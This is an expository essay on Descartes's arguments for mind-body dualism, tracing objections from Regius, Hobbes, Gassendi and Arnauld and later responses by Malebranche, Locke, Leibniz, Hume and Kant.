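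Henricus Regius, professor of medicine at Utrecht, raised this possibility. He had been an ally of Descartes, and in 1641 one of his students had publicly maintained that mind and body are two distinct substances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Henricus Regius*). In 1645 Regius sent Descartes a draft of a book denying that anyone could prove the soul to be more than a mode of the body. Late in 1647 an anonymous broadsheet with twenty-one theses on the human mind appeared in Utrecht. Cottingham (2012), in *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet*, names Regius as its author. Verbeek and Nolan (2016), in an entry with the same title, report that a student, Petrus Wassenaer, took the theses from Regius's book, restored some claims that Regius had cut to humour Descartes, and published them after the university stopped him from defending them in public. They think it unclear whether Regius was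 involved.

According to the second thesis, the nature of things seems to allow the mind to be either a substance or a mode of a bodily substance. According to the fifth, the fact that we can doubt the body but not the mind proves only that, as long as we can doubt the body, we cannot *say* that the mind is a mode of it. In the fourth thesis, the author states that Scripture puts it beyond doubt that the mind is a distinct substance, so he was not defending materialism. He denied only that reason could settle the question.

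Descartes replied within weeks, in his own *Comments on a Certain Broadsheet* (Portuguese translation 2021, *Comentário de René Descartes sobre um certo panfleto publicado na Bélgica*). He described his original argument as an inference from what we can doubt to a claim about concepts. Since we can be certain that the mind exists while denying that any body does, the concept of mind does not include the concept of body. He then argued that the fifth thesis refutes the second:

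1. Nobody can clearly understand a mode without also conceiving of the thing it is a mode of.
2. When we doubt that any body exists, we understand the mind without the body.
3. Therefore, at least while we are doubting, the mind is not a mode of the body.
4. Whatever is true of a thing's essence at one time is always true of it.
5. Therefore, the mind is never a mode of the body.

This is a better argument than Polyander's, because it does not treat being doubtful as a property of bodies. Line 1 is plausible for dents, since nobody can understand what a dent is without the idea of something dented. But line 1 is about understanding a mode *clearly*, and the doubt in line 2 shows only that we can think of the mind without thinking of a body. A child can think about the heat of her bath without having heard of molecules, although the heat consists in the way the molecules move. She does not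 yet understand clearly what heat is, and someone who thinks about her mind while doubting her body may be in the same position. The argument needs the further premise that what the doubter understands while doubting is the whole essence of the mind, and the doubt does not support that premise.

Descartes also complained that the second thesis was self-contradictory. I may or may not be writing at this moment, but a thing cannot have or lack its essence in this way. If the mind is a substance, it cannot by nature be a mode. He admitted that he could have excused the author's ignorance if the author had said only that he saw no reason to consider the mind a substance rather than a mode. But the objection to the argument from doubt requires only that ignorance. The masked man's nature settles whether he is my father, but I still do not know whether he is.

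The broadsheet also offered an alternative to treating the mind as a mode. Thought and extension (taking up space) might be two attributes of a single subject, since they are different but not opposed. Descartes answered that each constitutes the nature of a substance, and that a simple subject with both would have two natures, which is a contradiction. His answer relies on another premise, that no substance can have more than one principal attribute. De Libera, in *Remarques sur un placard*, notes that Marleen Rozemond calls this the "Attribute Premise" and finds that Descartes usually leaves it unstated when he argues for the real distinction between mind and body. Without it, someone could accept that the concept of thought does not include the concept of extension and still hold that one thing both thinks and takes up space.

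### Doubt that nobody could ever remove

Doyle defends the argument from doubt by strengthening its premises. He discusses Gary Hatfield's example of the Joker, who cannot doubt that Batman exists, because the two are together, but can doubt that Bruce Wayne exists, because his henchmen may have killed Wayne. The Joker does not know that Batman is Bruce Wayne. Doyle objects that the Joker could find this out, whereas nobody could become certain that a body exists, because any observation of a brain might be part of a dream and there is no standpoint outside every mind from which to check. He concludes that the argument relies on knowledge of what can and cannot be known, rather than on ignorance.

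But the masked man argument remains invalid even if the ignorance is permanent. Suppose the robber burned his mask and died at sea, leaving no trace of who he was. Even if I know that nobody will ever be able to identify him, he could still have been my father.

Doyle's formal version comes from the Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland, who set it out in 1988 in order to reject it:

1. I can know my mental states by introspection.
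2. I cannot know my brain states by introspection.
3. Therefore, my mental states are not brain states.

Churchland agreed that being knowable by introspection is a genuine property, so this argument is valid, but he denied line 2. If mental states are brain states, then people know some of their brain states by introspection, whether or not they realise it. He compared line 2 to the claim that nobody can know the average kinetic energy of molecules by touch. A person who can feel that the summer air is about 21°C can learn to feel that its molecules have an average energy of about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, because her skin has been responding to that energy all along.

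Doyle replies that Descartes gave a reason to accept line 2, namely that we can always doubt the existence of the body, whereas nobody has given a comparable reason in the case of molecules. But that reason shows only that introspection cannot make a person certain that she is in a brain state. It does not establish line 2, the claim that none of the states she knows by introspection is a brain state. A state may be a brain state even if she can't be certain that it is, just as the man at my door may be a plumber even if I could never prove it.

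Doyle also denies that line 2 begs the question, because it implies dualism only when combined with line 1 and Leibniz's law. But both sides accept line 1 and Leibniz's law, so they disagree only about line 2.

A premise about how much introspection tells us would close the gap. Suppose that knowing a pain by introspection means knowing everything essential to it. Then if the pain were essentially a brain state, the woman with the toothache could find this out just by attending to the ache. She can't, so the pain is not essentially a brain state. This argument is valid, but her certainty that the pain is occurring is not enough to support the premise, since she could have that certainty and know very little about what pain is. Nick Zangwill defended Descartes along these lines in 2005, saying that there is "no masked essence" of the mind. Doyle thinks this misrepresents Descartes, who told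 Arnauld that no human being can know that his understanding of a thing leaves nothing out. On Doyle's account, that is why Descartes had to bring God into his own argument for dualism.

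## The argument of the Sixth Meditation and Arnauld's objection, 1641

Descartes's main argument for dualism starts from what he could clearly and distinctly understand, not from what he could doubt. He gave it in the *Sixth Meditation*, after arguing that God exists and is not a deceiver. In Descartes's text it takes up one paragraph, and the steps are roughly these:

1. God can make whatever I clearly and distinctly understand, exactly as I understand it.
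2. So if I can clearly and distinctly understand one thing without another, God can make the one exist without the other.
3. If one thing can exist without another, they are two things.
4. I have a clear and distinct idea of myself as a thing that thinks and is not extended.
5. I have a distinct idea of body as a thing that is extended and does not think.
6. Therefore, I am really distinct from my body and can exist without it.

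Line 3 is true because nothing can exist without itself. If a ring could survive the destruction of its box, the ring is not the box, even if nobody ever takes it out. In the same way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a real distinction between mind and body means only that each could exist alone if God chose, not that either ever does. Descartes added that the kind of power needed to separate them makes no difference, so a miracle would be enough.

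This argument avoids the masked man fallacy because being able to exist without a body, unlike being open to doubt, is a property that I have or lack however I am described. If the argument fails, one of its premises is false.

### What the cogito contributes

The cogito supports line 4, because Descartes stayed certain that he existed while supposing that there were no bodies, and so could form an idea of himself that left bodies out. Certainty appears in none of the six lines, and it matters to the argument only as evidence that he has this idea.

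Descartes needed other sources for the rest of the argument. The cogito does not support line 5, because someone who knows only that she is thinking does not know what bodies are or whether any think. Lines 1 and 2 rely on God's power and on the rule that clear and distinct perceptions are true. Descartes told Arnauld that if he had wanted only ordinary certainty, he could have stopped at the *Second Meditation*, since people usually assume that things are as they perceive them. But he had raised a doubt about that assumption, and he needed the next three *Meditations* to remove it.

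In the *Second Replies*, Descartes challenged his critics to suggest a better test of whether two things are distinct than whether we can understand them separately. If they said that two things are distinct when each can exist without the other, they would have to explain how they know that each can. Having seen one without the other would not be enough, because a single thing can appear in different places and forms and be mistaken for two. The challenge is fair, but the lack of a better test does not show that Descartes's is reliable.

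### Hobbes: the thing that thinks may be a body

In the *Third Objections* to the *Meditations*, Thomas Hobbes agreed that Descartes was thinking and therefore existed, but objected when Descartes went on to call himself a mind, an understanding and a reason. One might as well argue, Hobbes wrote, "I am walking, therefore I am a walk". A walk is something a walker does, and understanding is something a thinker does or is able to do. The thinker may be a body, and Hobbes complained that Descartes had assumed otherwise without proof.

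Descartes replied that "walk" refers only to an act, whereas "thought" can refer to an act, a power or the thing that has the power. He had meant the thing, so he was not confusing a thinker with its thinking. He had also left open whether that thing was a body until the *Sixth Meditation*.

Hobbes also argued that the thinker must be a body. We cannot conceive of an act without a subject that performs it, and he believed that we can only understand this subject as bodily. He cited Descartes's example of a piece of wax, which changes colour, hardness and shape as it melts but is still taken to be the same matter. Descartes accepted that every act needs a subject but denied that the subject has to be a body. He was right that Hobbes had given no good reason to think it does, since the wax shows only that *bodily* changes happen to a body.

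Descartes then explained how he would settle the question. We know substances only through their acts and properties. Size, shape and motion all involve extension, so we call whatever has them a body. Understanding, willing, imagining and sensing all involve thought or consciousness, so we call whatever has them a mind. We ask only afterwards whether the two names refer to one thing or two. Descartes thought the answer was easy because thought and extension have nothing in common. But a coin's weight and price have very little in common, and both belong to the same coin. Descartes therefore needed the argument of the *Sixth Meditation* to show that the thing that thinks is not also extended.

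### Gassendi: what kind of thing?

In the *Fifth Objections*, Gassendi did not dispute that Descartes was a thinking thing, but he complained that this was already known and that Descartes should have been finding out "what kind of thing" he was. He argued that someone who wants a better than ordinary knowledge of wine needs to learn what it is made of, not just that it is a liquid from grapes, white or red, sweet and intoxicating. He thought Descartes's account of himself was no better than the answer of a blind man who feels the sun's heat and, when asked what the sun is, says that it is a heating thing.

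Gassendi suggested instead that the soul might be a very fine vapour, distilled from the blood and spread through the pores of the body. He granted that such a soul could leave the body, as the smell of an apple can linger in the air. So even if Descartes proved that he was distinct from his limbs, he might still be a body of another kind. Gassendi thought Descartes had never shown that a body, especially one made of such fine matter, cannot think.

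Descartes answered that his argument covered every kind of body. When he supposed that no bodies existed, he included winds and vapours, and he could still recognise himself as a thinking thing. This is a good answer to the suggestion that he had overlooked vapours, but it does not show that he was not one. As he had admitted, the things he was supposing not to exist might be the same thing as the "I" he knew.

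Descartes answered the question about wine by saying that Gassendi seemed to want to know the mind's colour and smell, or how much salt, sulphur and mercury it contained. He thought that we understand a substance by knowing its attributes, and that we know more attributes of the mind than of anything else, because for every attribute we find in the wax, such as its whiteness or hardness, the mind has a matching one, the power to know that whiteness or hardness.

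This reply does not give Gassendi what he asked for. A list of the things a mind can know shows only what the mind can do, just as a list of the fabrics that wine stains does not show what is in the wine. Descartes's better answer is that there may be nothing further to find. Wine has a hidden make-up that explains why it intoxicates, but if thinking is the whole nature of the mind, no deeper ingredient explains why the mind thinks. Gassendi assumed that thinking has a hidden explanation, as wine's power to intoxicate does. Descartes assumed that thinking is what it is to be a mind, just as he regarded taking up space as what it is to be a body. The cogito does not settle this disagreement, since I would be just as certain that I was thinking in either case.

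### Arnauld's triangle

Arnauld was in his late twenties and preparing for a doctorate in theology when he wrote the *Fourth Objections*. Descartes called them the best set of objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld*. Unlike Hobbes and Gassendi, Arnauld argued from within Descartes's system, and he did not deny that God can make whatever we clearly and distinctly understand. He asked how much we must understand about a thing before we can rely on this principle.

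Descartes had already admitted that we can think of some things separately even though they cannot exist separately. He had told Caterus, the Dutch priest who wrote the *First Objections*, that we can think of a body's motion without thinking of its shape, although nothing that moves could lack a shape. We do this by abstraction, attending to one feature and leaving out the rest. Arnauld suspected that Descartes had done the same when he thought of himself without a body.

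Arnauld began by pointing out that line 5 is little help. People who think that minds are bodies do not think that all bodies are minds, so they agree that we can understand a body without including anything mental. Jonathan Bennett illustrates the point in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), a modernised English version of the exchanges. An animal can be a mammal without being a marmoset, but it does not follow that a marmoset can exist without being a mammal. Descartes had to show that we can fully understand a mind without including anything bodily.

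Arnauld's main example comes from geometry. Draw a semicircle with a diameter of 10 cm, and join any other point on the curve to both ends of the diameter. The three points form a triangle with a right angle at the point on the curve. If one of the shorter sides is 6 cm long, the other is 8 cm, and

6² + 8² = 36 + 64 = 100 = 10².

By Pythagoras's theorem, the square on the hypotenuse, the longest side of a right-angled triangle, equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides.

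Now imagine a man who knows that the triangle is right-angled but has not learned the theorem. He doubts that the squares are equal, or a bad argument has convinced him that they are not. He could reason as Descartes does:

1. I clearly and distinctly understand that this triangle is right-angled.
2. I can deny that the squares are equal and remain certain that the triangle is right-angled.
3. God can make whatever I clearly and distinctly understand, exactly as I understand it.
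4. Therefore, God can make a right-angled triangle in which the squares are not equal.

The man's conclusion is false, because the equality belongs to the nature of the triangle whether or not he knows it. Arnauld could see only one reply, that the man does not perceive the triangle clearly and distinctly. But the man is as certain that his triangle has a right angle as Descartes is that he exists. If the man can still miss something essential to the triangle, Descartes may have missed something essential to himself, namely that he is extended.

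Arnauld also suggested how Descartes could have formed an incomplete idea of himself. Descartes inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking, so his idea of himself naturally contained only thinking. Geometers similarly think of a line as length without breadth, although nothing in the world has length without breadth. Perhaps a thinking thing is an extended thing with the special power of thinking, and Descartes had considered only that power.

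### Complete and adequate knowledge

Arnauld had assumed that the argument required *adequate* knowledge of the mind. Descartes replied that it required only *complete* knowledge, and he defined the two as follows:

- Knowledge of a thing is *adequate* if it contains every property that the thing has.
- Knowledge of a thing is *complete* if it includes enough of the thing's attributes for me to recognise it as a substance, something that can exist by itself.

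Descartes replied that we cannot know our knowledge is adequate unless God tells us, so a test that required us to know this could never show that any two things are distinct. He said it is enough that we have not made our knowledge inadequate ourselves by abstraction.

In Descartes's examples, I can understand a hand as a complete thing, although it is also part of a larger whole. I cannot understand a surface as complete without adding depth, because a surface cannot exist without something that it is the surface of. Descartes thought that the mind is like the hand, because I can understand a thing that doubts, wills and understands without adding any size or shape to it.

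Descartes gave the same answer to the question of how "I know of nothing else that belongs to my essence" could lead to "nothing else belongs to my essence". He allowed that he might have many properties he did not know about, but argued that the ones he did know were enough for him to exist. So God could have made him with those alone, and whatever he could exist without is not part of his essence.

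Descartes then gave three reasons why the triangle was a bad comparison. One was that mind and body are both things, whereas the equality of the squares is only a property, which nobody would expect to exist by itself. Another was that mind and body can each be understood without the other, while in the triangle the separation works in only one direction. We can understand that a triangle is right-angled without realising that the squares are equal, but he claimed that we cannot clearly understand that the squares are equal without realising that the triangle is right-angled.

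Descartes's remaining reason was that not thinking of a property is different from denying it. The man in Arnauld's example can think about a right-angled triangle without thinking about the squares on its sides, but he cannot distinctly understand one in which the square on the hypotenuse differs from the sum of the other two. Descartes believed that he could, however, deny that the mind has size and shape and still understand it as a thing that could exist.

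### Whether the reply succeeds

The claim about one-way separation looks false. A child can check that 3² + 4² = 5², and so know that in a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 the square on the longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two, without knowing that the triangle has a right angle. Descartes could say that the child does not understand the triangle *clearly*. But then Arnauld can say the same of the man who doubts the theorem, and ask again how Descartes knows that he understands his own mind any better.

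Arnauld could restate his worry without relying on the equality of the squares, which is not a thing. He could ask whether the thinking thing is complete as Descartes conceives it, or whether it is a body that Descartes has recognised by only one of its powers. Thinking lets me recognise that a substance exists, since something has to do the thinking, just as a knock at the door lets me recognise that someone is outside. It doesn't follow that the visitor could exist with only the properties I learn about from the knock, or that the substance could exist with only the power of thought.

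Descartes's strongest point is the difference between leaving out a property of a thing and denying that the thing has it. If I try to conceive of motion by itself, I find that I need a moving body, and that this body must have some shape. When I conceive of doubting, I find that I need a doubter, but not that the doubter must have a shape or weight. So the ideas of motion and thought differ, and Arnauld's comparison with lines and surfaces does not explain the difference away.

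Arnauld's man also thinks he can deny the equality and still have a possible triangle. Descartes says that he can't do this distinctly, and we know Descartes is right because there is a proof of the theorem. But the contradiction was there before anyone had found a proof and could point to it. The idea of a mind without a body may similarly contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Careful people have looked for one without success, which is some evidence that there is none, but it does not give Descartes the certainty he wanted.

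The reply shows that Descartes could think of himself without including anything bodily or ignoring anything that obviously had to be there. It does not show that nothing bodily belongs to his essence. To reach that conclusion, he relied on the claim that he could exist with only the properties he knew of. Someone who thinks minds are bodies will deny this claim, and the cogito does not support it, because I can be certain that I exist and am thinking without knowing everything my existence requires.

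Arnauld and Gassendi both offered evidence that thinking requires a body. Arnauld remarked that the power of thought seems to be asleep in infants and extinguished in the mad, and Gassendi said that the mind grows and decays with the body. Descartes answered that a craftsman works badly with a faulty tool, but this does not show that his skill comes from the tool. The body might likewise hinder thinking without producing it. It is also possible that the body does produce thinking, but Descartes preferred his own explanation because he could conceive of a mind without a body.

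Arnauld seems to have been satisfied. He sent Descartes further questions anonymously in 1648, and he later defended a Cartesian philosophy of his own. *L'âme et le corps* (2017) treats it as a puzzle that he dropped his objection.

Some scholars doubt that Descartes inferred what is possible from what he could conceive. According to a review of Almog's book *What Am I?*, Almog thinks the exchange with Arnauld shows Descartes rejecting that inference, and that a human being's mind and body cannot exist apart. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because the *Sixth Meditation* concludes that "I" can exist without my body, and Descartes told Arnauld he had shown that the mind can exist without the body.

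### From two things to a non-physical mind

Rodriguez-Pereyra (2008), in *Descartes's Substance Dualism and His Independence Conception of Substance*, argues that even if the argument is sound, it does not establish that the mind is non-physical. He includes the reply to Arnauld in the premises, so that they concern what I conceive clearly, distinctly *and completely*. It then follows that mind and body are two substances, and that a mind could exist without any material properties. But my mind could be a different thing from my body, and be able to exist without size or shape, and still have both, just as a painted house could exist without paint. Stephen Yablo, who defends Descartes against Arnauld in *The real distinction between mind and body* (1990), also thinks that Descartes shows at best that mind and body are separable.

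Rodriguez-Pereyra based his version of the argument on one that Margaret Wilson published in 1978, in which two things are really distinct if each can exist apart from the other. He objects that two modes of a single substance can pass this test. A ball can stop rolling and stay round, or be squashed out of shape and keep moving, but its roundness and its motion are not two substances. He therefore uses separability to show only that mind and body are two, and completeness to show that they are substances.

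Descartes could rule out an extended mind with the premise he used against the Utrecht broadsheet, that a substance has only one principal attribute. Rozemond (1995), in *Descartes's case for dualism*, argues that his argument depends on this premise and that it is a mistake to understand it in terms of separability. On this reading, each substance has a nature that consists in a single attribute, and all its other qualities are ways of having that attribute. Doubting and willing are ways of thinking, while being round and moving are ways of being extended. Levy (2018), in *Il concetto cartesiano di attributo principale*, credits Rozemond's paper with reviving the debate among English-speaking scholars about whether Descartes needs this hidden premise.

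Descartes held that a created substance needs nothing except God in order to exist, and Rodriguez-Pereyra finds in this view a reason to accept that a substance has only one principal attribute. If a mind and its attribute of thought were two things, the mind would need the attribute as well as God, so they must be one thing. A single substance could then have both thought and extension as principal attributes only if thought and extension were the same attribute.

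To finish the argument, Descartes would have to show that thought and extension are different attributes. Rodriguez-Pereyra says Descartes does this with another version of the separability argument, so Arnauld can raise his objection again. The strict definition of a substance, as something that needs nothing but God, also makes it harder for me to know that I am one. I would have to know that my thinking does not need a brain, and I cannot learn this just by noticing that I am thinking.

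Given the requirement of completeness, Descartes also could not argue directly that the woman's toothache and her brain state are two complete things, each able to exist without the other. A pain is not a complete thing, because someone must have it. Descartes held that he could understand himself as a whole without the power of sensation, but could not understand sensation without a thinking substance to which it belongs. He would therefore first have to show that the woman herself is not a body, and then infer that her pain is not a state of a body.

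Even so, Descartes thought that pain arises because the mind is so closely joined to the body that the two form a single whole, and that a mind on its own would not feel it. A pilot learns of damage to his ship by looking at it. If my mind were in my body only as a pilot is in a ship, I would notice an injury in the same way, without feeling pain.

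## Certain that I exist, ignorant of what I am: Malebranche to Kant

Most of Descartes's major successors accepted that he could be certain of his own existence. Between 1674 and 1787, several of them, including some who believed in an immaterial soul, denied that he could know from this certainty what he was.

### Malebranche on inner feeling

Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), a French priest and philosopher, agreed with Descartes that mind and body are two kinds of substance. But in *The Search after Truth*, which began to appear in 1674, he denied that anyone has a clear idea of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Malebranche’s Theory of Ideas and Vision in God* explains that he thought we know bodies through ideas, which he took to be the natures of things as they exist in God's understanding. He thought we know our own minds only through an inner feeling (*sentiment intérieur*)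 that accompanies every thought and sensation. Through this feeling we know that the mind and its states exist, but not what they are. In his view, God has an idea of the mind but does not let us see it.

Someone who understands extension can use geometry to work out which shapes a body could have, without examining any bodies. We have no comparable way to work out which sensations a mind could have. Malebranche argued that a person who had never felt pain or heat could not discover, by reflecting on his mind, that it was capable of feeling them.

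Descartes had told Gassendi that we know more attributes of the mind than of anything else. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Malebranche rejected Descartes's claim that we know the soul at least as well as we know the body. Malebranche defended his own view in the eleventh of sixteen clarifications he added to the *Search* in 1678, in answer to critics (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche*). There he pointed out that when Cartesians want to know whether colour belongs to minds or to bodies, they consult their idea of extension, not an idea of the mind. They find no colour in extension, so they assign it to the mind by elimination.

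Malebranche thought sensations were as obscure as the mind that has them, and he called even strong and lively ones "full of darkness". The woman with the toothache knows that her ache exists, but she does not learn what an ache is by feeling it. Malebranche would therefore have rejected what philosophers now call revelation, the thesis that we learn what an experience essentially is by having it.

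How could he be a dualist without a clear idea of the mind? His argument relied on his clear idea of body. Malebranche, in *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion* (1688), devoted part of the first dialogue to the soul's distinctness from the body, and the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A body is nothing but extension, so all its properties are relations of distance, such as size, shape and motion.
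2. Pleasures, desires and pains are not relations of distance.
3. Therefore, pleasures, desires and pains are not properties of a body, and whatever has them is not a body.

This argument depends on line 1, the claim that we know everything a body can be. It doesn't rely on certainty or on any knowledge of the mind's nature.

### Locke and thinking matter

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) did not think we know bodies that well. In the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) he accepted the cogito, and added that if I know I feel pain, I am as certain of my own existence as of the pain.

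But he thought we might never know whether a purely material thing can think. He saw no contradiction in supposing that God had given suitably arranged matter "some degrees of sense, perception, and thought." He made an exception for God, arguing that matter has no thought of its own, so the first, eternal thinking being cannot be material.

Locke argued that, as far as we can conceive, bodies can only strike and move other bodies. Yet damage to a tooth produces pain. We cannot see how motion could cause pain, so everyone has to admit that God gave motion this effect. A dualist believes that God made an immaterial soul feel the pain. Locke asked why God could not have made the body itself feel it, since we understand the one arrangement no better than the other.

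Locke also complained that people embrace either an unextended soul or thinking matter because they find the other inconceivable, and overlook the equal difficulties of the view they adopt. He believed that our doubts about the thing that thinks in us confirm that it exists, but that we have to put up with "the ignorance of what kind of being it is". He did not deny that the soul is immaterial, but said that he was discussing knowledge, not probability. He also said that morality and religion did not need a proof of immateriality, because God could bring us back to life whatever we are made of.

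A follower of Malebranche could object that thought is not the sort of property extension can have. In the 1690s Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, challenged Locke's suggestion that matter might think, and Locke replied by citing Newton's theory of gravity. Bodies attract one another, although nothing in our idea of an extended, solid thing explains how they could. So God can give bodies powers that we could not derive from our idea of body, and gravity is one. This is a good reply to line 1 of Malebranche's argument. It does not show that thought is such a power, but Locke claimed only that it might be.

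Physicalists cannot simply count Locke as one of them, however. If God has to *add* thought to matter, he could presumably have made matter with exactly the same arrangement but without thought. The physical facts would then not determine whether anything thinks. On this reading, Locke's thinking matter is an example of property dualism.

### Leibniz on the argument from doubt

Leibniz thought that Locke's suggestion led towards materialism, and by the early eighteenth century he had come to see Descartes as an ally against materialism, according to Anfray's *Leibniz and Descartes* (2019). But he had already rejected Descartes's reasoning in a 1691 commentary on the first two parts of the *Principles of Philosophy*. The manuscript circulated among a few scholars in the Netherlands from June 1692, but Dutch booksellers would not print it, and it was not published until long after Leibniz's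 death.

In *Animadversiones ad Cartesii principia*, Leibniz accepted the cogito as a first truth and said there were others. He argued that I am conscious of my thoughts as well as of myself thinking, so "various things are thought by me" is as certain as "I think". He concluded that I exist and that I am affected in various ways.

Leibniz then turned to the eighth article of the *Principles*, which gives a version of the argument from doubt that starts from what Descartes can *suppose* not to exist. He was surprised that such a distinguished man had relied so heavily on such a weak sophism.

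Leibniz's criticism relies on the difference between supposing and doubting. Someone who believes that the soul is a body will not let Descartes suppose that there are no bodies while his soul exists, because on her view that is a contradiction. She will let him *doubt* whether there are bodies, as long as he does not know what his soul is, and he can still see clearly that his soul exists. It follows only that he can doubt whether his soul is a body, and Leibniz wrote that no instrument of torture would extract anything more from the argument.

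He blamed the mistake on Descartes's advice, a few articles earlier, to treat whatever is doubtful as false. Gassendi had complained in 1641 that this seemed "more like adopting a new prejudice than relinquishing an old one" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and Leibniz said much the same. If I only doubt that bodies exist, I have no right to reason as though they don't.

Leibniz also said that the argument would succeed if we knew the soul's nature as perfectly as we know its existence, because then anything that did not appear to us in the soul would not be in it. In a later revision he remarked that Descartes should have supported the assumption that we have such knowledge, which Malebranche had given reasons to think false.

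Leibniz still believed that the soul is immaterial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, he thought that whatever is conscious must be truly one, as the "I" is, whereas a machine or a lump of matter is a collection of parts. He also held that shapes and motions cannot explain perception. In the *Monadology* (1714) he imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. The argument from unity starts from the fact that one subject has many perceptions, and does not depend on anyone being certain of anything.

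### Thoughts without a thinker

Leibniz's "various things are thought by me" mentions both the thoughts and the one who has them. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume looked for an experience that could have given him the idea of this thinker. He held that every simple idea is a copy of some earlier sensation or feeling. The idea of a self that remains the same throughout a person's life would therefore have to come from an equally constant feeling, but pain and pleasure, grief and joy all come and go. Since he found only passing perceptions in himself, he concluded that a person is "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions".

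The search may have been bound to fail. A photographer can look through every picture she has taken and never find herself behind the camera, but somebody took the pictures. If the self is what has perceptions, it need not turn up as one of them. In an appendix published in 1740, Hume himself admitted that he could not explain what unites a series of perceptions in one mind. (Ryle later credited him with a separate difficulty about looking inward, that nobody can coolly inspect their own panic or fury.)

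Georg Christoph Lichtenberg (1742–1799), a German physicist known for his aphorisms, drew a similar lesson about the cogito in his notebooks. He proposed that we should say "it thinks", as Germans say *es blitzt* ("it is lightning") without implying that some thing does the flashing. He thought that even saying *cogito* is too much if we translate it as "I think", although he allowed that we need to assume an "I" for practical purposes. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). When he looked at his table, he was certain at once that a brown colour was being seen, but not that *he* was seeing it. In 1945 he wrote that Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts", because the word "I" is grammatically convenient but does not describe anything given in experience.

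A defender of the cogito can reply that people are aware of their experiences as their own. The woman with the toothache feels the ache as hers from the start, without having to work out whose it is. "There is an ache" would also be true if her sister had an ache and she did not. So Lichtenberg's wording leaves out something she is certain of, namely that it hurts *her*.

The impersonal wording also fails to show whether two thoughts belong to the same thinker. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that the washing is outside. If one person has both thoughts, she can conclude that the washing is getting wet, but if two strangers have one each, neither can. "There is a thought that it is raining, and there is a thought that the washing is outside" describes both cases. Bernard Williams argued in 1978 that to tell such cases apart we have to say where each thought occurs,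 or for whom, which brings back something with the same function as "I".

This reply makes no claim about substance. It takes "I" to refer to whatever has the ache, which could be an animal, a soul or, as Russell suggested, something that lasts only for a moment. Even Hume could accept the reply if he were allowed to say that the ache belongs to a certain bundle of perceptions. The reply therefore answers Lichtenberg's objection, but it leaves the nature of the "I" too open to support dualism.

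### Kant's Paralogisms

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) tried to explain why people so easily turn this thin "I" into an immaterial soul. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), he examined "rational psychology", a supposed science that derives the nature of the soul from the thought "I think" alone. Its proofs are meant to show that the soul is a substance, has no parts, remains the same over time, and is distinct from bodies.

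Kant called these proofs *paralogisms*. A logical paralogism is an argument with an invalid form, whatever it is about. In a transcendental paralogism, the invalid step has a source in human reason itself, so we are still tempted by it after we have found the mistake, though it need not mislead us. Kant compared illusions of this kind to the rising moon, which looks larger even to an astronomer who knows that it is not. *Kant's First Paralogism* adds that, on his view, the illusion explains only why people are tempted to make dogmatic claims about the self. They actually make the mistake when, under the illusion's influence, particular unsound arguments persuade them.

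In the second edition, Kant set out the main argument as a syllogism:

1. Whatever we can think of only as a subject exists only as a subject, and is therefore a substance.
2. A thinking being, considered simply as thinking, can be thought of only as a subject.
3. Therefore, a thinking being exists only as a subject, that is, as a substance.

A subject here is something that has properties but is not itself a property of anything else. A dent is not a subject in this sense, because it is a property of a door. Line 2 is plausible because whenever I think about anything, I am the one thinking it, and I cannot treat myself, as the thinker, as a feature of something else.

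Kant argued that the middle term, the phrase that is supposed to connect the two premises, has a different meaning in each line. The phrase is "can be thought of only as a subject". Line 1 is about objects, the sort of thing we could come across in experience and study. If every way of thinking about such an object treats it as a subject, it is a substance. Line 2 is about the activity of thinking and leaves out all objects. It means only that the "I" always occupies the position of the thinker in its own thoughts, whatever sort of thing "I" may refer to.

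A simpler argument has the same fault:

1. Whatever is always here never moves.
2. I am always here.
3. Therefore, I never move.

In the first line, "here" means one particular place. In the second it means wherever I am, so the line is true even if I am on a train. It is true because of how the word "here" works, and it contains no information about my travels. Kant thought line 2 of the original syllogism was similarly empty. It implies only that when I think about my own existence, I have to use myself as the subject of the judgement. This is a tautology, and I learn nothing from it about how I exist.

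In 1781 Kant had been willing to let people call the soul a substance, as long as they inferred nothing further from this, such as that the soul outlasts the body. Rational psychologists wanted to draw exactly that inference, and calling the soul a substance was of little use to them without it.

### One thought, one thinker

Kant called the argument that the soul has no parts the "Achilles" of rational psychology, meaning its strongest argument. It resembles Leibniz's argument from the unity of the "I". If each word of a line of poetry were in a different person's mind, nobody would be thinking the whole line. According to the argument, a thought with many parts therefore requires a thinker without parts.

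Kant replied first that nothing in our concepts rules out many things acting together to produce a single thought, just as the motions of a body's parts together make up the motion of the whole body. Second, the idea "I" seems simple because it has so little in it, and this doesn't show that the self is simple, just as a dot on a map can stand for a city though the dot has no visible parts.

Kant treated sameness over time in a similar way. I must regard all the experiences I remember as mine. But Kant imagined a row of substances, each passing its states and its consciousness of them to the next, as one elastic ball can strike another and pass on its whole motion. The last substance would remember all the experiences as its own, although most of them had belonged to earlier substances.

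The last of the four proofs is the closest to Descartes. In the first edition it was about whether we can doubt that there are bodies. In the second it was about the claim that I, as a thinking being, am distinct from things outside me, including my body. Kant agreed that I distinguish myself from them, but he thought this was trivially true, since by "other things" I mean the things that I think of as distinct from myself. He held that I do not learn from this whether I could be conscious of myself without things outside me, or whether I could exist as a thinking being without being human.

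Kant's argument bears directly on the *Sixth Meditation*. He argues that self-consciousness would give me an idea of myself that leaves bodies out even if my thinking depended entirely on my body. Descartes could answer that his idea is of a complete thing and not just of a thinker's role in its thoughts. But he would then need to get that idea from somewhere other than the cogito.

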